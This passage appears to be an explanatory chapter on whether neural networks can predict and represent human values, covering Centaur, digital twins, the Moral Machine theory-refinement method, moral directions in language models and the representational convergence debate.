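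In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding changed the text that Centaur received in the four tasks it had predicted best. When they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still beat those models on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions.

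That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict participants, not to obey instructions. Anyone who read an order to choose J, and then a record of a participant choosing other letters, would reasonably expect the participant to keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text on every task, so it made some use of the instructions.

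Live Science reported in 2026 that Liu and Ding hadn't addressed Centaur's success with new participants and new tasks. But predicting new participants is weak evidence against a shortcut, because new participants have the same habits of repeating and switching as everyone else. Success on new tasks is better evidence, although those habits may carry over to some of the tasks.

Other critics accept the predictions but deny that they explain anything about the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thinking. *Science* (2025) reports complaints that the model can recall more digits and respond faster than a person could. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs can't show that a system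 works as people do.

Binz and colleagues found that, after the extra training, Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. This shows that the model and the brain share some information, but the model could use it quite differently. Centaur is still a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, since nobody has shown that it reproduces the causal process in a brain.

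### Digital twins

Survey researchers have tried to predict how a particular person would answer new questions by giving a language model that person's answers to many others. They call the result a digital twin.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a widely used dataset for building models of individual people, called twins. In it, 2,058 Americans took personality tests, solved problems, made economic choices and answered many other questions. The twins predicted their answers with about 72 per cent accuracy. People don't always give the same answers when asked again, so researchers also divide a twin's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own answers. This raises the figure to 88 per cent, which implies that people reproduced their own answers with about 82 per cent accuracy.

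*Synthetic Personalities* also gives results for twins built from interviews. On the same kind of adjusted measure, these twins scored 83 per cent on a large American social survey, compared with 74 per cent for twins built only from demographic details. The interview-based twins scored 66 per cent on economic games, where people make choices instead of giving opinions.

High scores can be misleading if most people would give similar answers anyway. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with simpler methods on questions unlike those used to build them:

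| What the prediction used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 |
| The person's full set of answers | 0.748 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers improved accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The twins may have been predicting what people of a certain age, sex and education usually answer. The interview results suggest personal information helps in some cases, perhaps when the new questions are close to what the person has talked about.

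Twins can also match a group's overall results without matching its individual members. Suppose 70 out of 100 people say they would never read someone else's diary. If a researcher assigns "never" to 70 twins at random, the twins match the group result exactly, but only about 58 of them give the same answer as the person they model. If all 100 twins answer "never", 70 of them match their person, but the twins overstate the share of people who say "never" by 30 percentage points.

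*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports this problem in the Twin-2K data. Researchers often compare two versions of a question to measure the effect of a change in wording or circumstances. In most of these comparisons, the twins' answers carried very little information about how individuals differed, even where the average effect looked plausible. In one well-known problem about risky choices, every twin that saw a given version gave the same answer, and the twins showed no effect. In other comparisons, the twins' answers carried a strong signal about individuals but got the average effect wrong.

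Researchers studying how a population would respond may not need accurate predictions of each person, but an assistant acting for Maria needs accurate predictions of her. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that a simulated person can give plausible, personal-sounding answers that don't match the real person's. If most people like Maria care about the privacy of diaries, her twin would probably leave the diary shut even if the twin contained nothing specific to her. A better test would use a case in which she differs from similar people, such as what she does when she thinks someone is in danger.

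### Using a network to improve a theory

Even if nobody understands a network, its predictions can show where a simpler theory goes wrong. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used a network in this way to study moral choices.

Agrawal and colleagues took their data from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. In one dilemma, the car can stay in its lane and kill a girl, an old woman and a dog who are crossing illegally, or swerve and kill a baby, a woman and a dog who are crossing legally. They used about 15 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

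The initial theory was simple. It gives each kind of character a worth, u, and adds up the worth of everyone on each side. It then subtracts a penalty from a side's total if the car would have to swerve to save that side, and another if the people on that side are crossing illegally. The Boltzmann formula, which treats mistakes as random, turns the two totals into the chance of saving each side. The theory has only 22 adjustable numbers, and anyone can understand what each one means.

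Next they trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers on the same decisions. The theory predicted better when there was little data, but the network predicted better when there was enough. So people's choices had to contain predictable patterns that the theory missed.

The obvious way to find those patterns is to look at the dilemmas where the theory disagrees most with the data. But the data contain noise. If f is the true pattern, g is the theory's prediction and σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected squared gap between the data and the theory is

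E[(f − g)²] + σ².

With millions of different dilemmas, the largest gaps between a theory's predictions and people's recorded choices will often come from noise. In the largest gap found, the theory predicted that 12 per cent of people would kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but 99.4 per cent of 649 people had apparently chosen to. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did so. Ordinary sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so something was probably wrong with that part of the data. The network predicted 17 per cent, close to the theory's figure.

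Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network instead. This works once the network's errors are small enough, because the network smooths out noise by learning from many similar dilemmas. The largest gaps now all involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one of these dilemmas, 30 per cent of people chose to kill the human, while the network predicted 27 per cent and the theory predicted 70. The theory went wrong because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in worth between a human and an animal.

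They added a rule that people prefer to save humans when the choice is between humans and animals. Another group of gaps suggested a rule in favour of the young. They added these and four similar rules, fitted the theory again and went back to the largest remaining gaps. After four rounds, the theory was as accurate as the network:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Original theory | 75.6% |
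| With six rules comparing the two sides | 76.0% |
| With more specific rules, such as one for doctors | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two rules or circumstances | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Predicting the choices in each dilemma from those people had already made in it would be 80.4 per cent accurate, so the theory and the network had both achieved most of the possible accuracy.

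Some of the later rules were less obvious. When the choice was between a human and a dog, people seemed to protect criminals less than other humans. They also seemed to excuse children who crossed illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. If it wasn't clear whether someone was crossing legally, people sometimes gave the benefit of the doubt to those they valued more. Agrawal and colleagues preregistered predictions about all three patterns and tested them on new participants. People saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. The benefit-of-the-doubt pattern appeared in every comparison where they had predicted it, and the pattern for children appeared in three of four.

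This experiment helps show whether a predictor learns high-level patterns that nobody wrote into it. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the network the first six rules as extra inputs, its predictions improved with small amounts of data but hardly at all with large amounts. They concluded that the original network could learn those distinctions from the data once it had enough examples. The result is a little less surprising because the designers of the Moral Machine had built their dilemmas around the same six comparisons.

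Agrawal and colleagues still had to look at the gaps themselves and come up with the description "humans versus animals." They consider this step valuable, partly because it keeps accidental features of the data out of the theory. They also had to interpret the results, and they suggest that people gave some pedestrians the benefit of the doubt because those people already wanted to save them. Most of us would call that a bias. The weaker protection for criminals could be a value that people would defend or a prejudice that they would reject on reflection. The network predicts both patterns but doesn't distinguish values from mistakes.

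### Searching for readable models

The same method now needs much less data. Binz and colleagues used Centaur as the flexible predictor in an experiment where fewer than 100 participants chose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. They gave the records to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the best expert only to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In those cases, people had chosen the product favored by a better expert even though the other had more positive ratings. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the formula improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

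Researchers have since automated more of the work. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes two approaches. In GeCCo, a language model writes theories of behaviour as short programs and revises them according to how well they predict. SPICE trains neural networks on behaviour, then looks for simple equations that describe what they learned. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes an approach meant to produce a theory in ordinary words.

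All of these searches can produce different programs that predict exactly the same behaviour, which *Toward an automated science of the mind* treats as a key challenge. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*. Their system evolves candidate programs, rejects those with an invalid structure and removes redundant parameters. In three tasks, its programs predicted behaviour about as well as models designed for each task. When they left out one of the last two steps, the programs were more likely to violate known constraints on behaviour, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate tests of people's abilities.

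Such a system could plausibly turn records of Maria's choices into a readable program, with a variable that increases when something is private. But Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain, because a program for the perfectly anti-rational Maria would predict the same choices and could be just as readable. Kwon and colleagues' checks help because they require more than accurate prediction. To separate wants from mistakes, someone would have to add requirements about what people can reasonably want.

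### Moral directions inside language models

Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people praise, blame and explain one another, so psychologists have given them the same questionnaires they give people. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024), Naama Rozen and colleagues compared the models' answers with the structure that Schwartz found in human values. How closely they matched depended on the wording of the prompt. One kind of prompt produced correlations between values much like those found in people, which suggests that the models had learned which values tend to go together.

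*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, finds that models' answers usually give a lot of weight to fairness, consequences and avoiding harm, and that they differ markedly from the moral preferences of people in some cultures. These tests measure how a model answers when asked for its own opinion, so a model could score quite unlike Maria and still predict her answers.

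Researchers can also look for moral concepts inside a model. At each step, a layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, h. A direction is another list, w, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, w · h. If the score is high for text about unfairness and low for other text, w is a simple signal for unfairness. Researchers can then steer the model by replacing h with h + αw, where α is a number they choose, and see whether its behaviour changes.

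*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies these methods to moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few groups such as care, fairness and loyalty. It reports a separate direction for each foundation. The directions appeared while the models were learning to predict text, and the later training that makes a model into an assistant only adjusted them. The arrangement of the directions resembled how people perceive the foundations, and steering along them changed the models' moral behaviour in predictable ways.

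These results support part of Wentworth's conjecture that predictive networks contain a simple embedding of human values. Training on prediction seems to produce simple internal signals for broad moral concepts. Steering strengthens the evidence because it shows that the model uses these signals, whereas a score that merely correlates with fairness might have no effect on what the model does.

But broad moral concepts are closer to what people's values are about than to any one person's values. Maria and her flatmate could share a concept of loyalty but differ in how much loyalty matters to them. It is also hard to tell, as with the reporter in the diamond example, whether a direction represents unfairness or only what people tend to call unfair.

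### Whether networks converge

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training data should learn similar concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening as networks improve. Huh and colleagues gave pairs of networks matching items, such as pictures and their captions, and checked whether the same items were close neighbours in both. Better language models agreed more with networks trained only on images, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

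Part of the trend may come from how researchers measure it. Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. When the researchers corrected for size, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared, but different networks still placed the same items close together.

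Networks' agreement about which concepts are close to each other could be enough to put diaries near private letters in most of them. This agreement is weaker evidence about values, because the tests mostly use pictures and descriptions of ordinary things. Networks could also converge on a concept because they all learned from people's writing. If so, someone with only a molecular model of Maria couldn't expect to find that concept as easily.

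### Learning values from similar cases

It matters which actions an agent represents as similar, because it uses those similarities to extend a few judgements to new cases. Suppose an agent has learned that reading a diary is worth −1 and returning a lost wallet is worth +1, and it estimates the value of a new action by averaging these values, weighted by similarity. If it represents looking through a phone as 0.9 similar to reading the diary and 0.1 similar to returning the wallet, it estimates −0.8. If it compares actions by the size of the objects involved, the similarities might be 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an estimate of +0.6. The agent may then discover its mistake only after looking through somebody's phone.

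In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether agents learn human values better when their measure of similarity between actions is close to people's. They collected written descriptions of actions and had people judge each action on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. They also collected similarity judgements for the actions from people and several language models. Learning agents then repeatedly chose actions and received rewards based on people's value judgements. Agents whose measure of similarity was closer to people's explored more safely and generalised better to new actions.

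The result fits Maxwell's transfer-learning argument about koalas, because good concepts reduced what an agent had to learn by trial and error. The agents still needed people's judgements, though. They aimed at what people said about each action, so if everyone had misjudged an action, judging similarity as people do would have helped an agent extend the mistake to similar actions.

### Knowing values and acting on them

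A network trained to predict people has to predict both Maria and people who snoop. To continue a story about a man who reads his sister's diary, it may need to represent that she would mind and that he will read it anyway. Information about what people value helps with both kinds of prediction, but neither kind trains the network to protect anyone's privacy.

The same is true of good moral advice. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research by Aharoni and colleagues in which people rated language models' advice on real dilemmas above that of professional ethicists. It also cites studies by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) and Hosseini and Khanna (2026) that found models' stated moral positions can differ from their decisions. People's can too, but Maria's friends can usually tell whether she means what she says about privacy, because they have seen how she behaves when protecting it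 is inconvenient.

An internal signal for a moral concept doesn't guarantee that a model will act on that concept, because someone can steer the model away from fairness as well as towards it. An engineer who wants an assistant for Maria would therefore need to test both what the model predicts about her and how it acts. He could ask the model whether she would mind it reading her diary, and later give it a task that it could finish faster by reading the diary.
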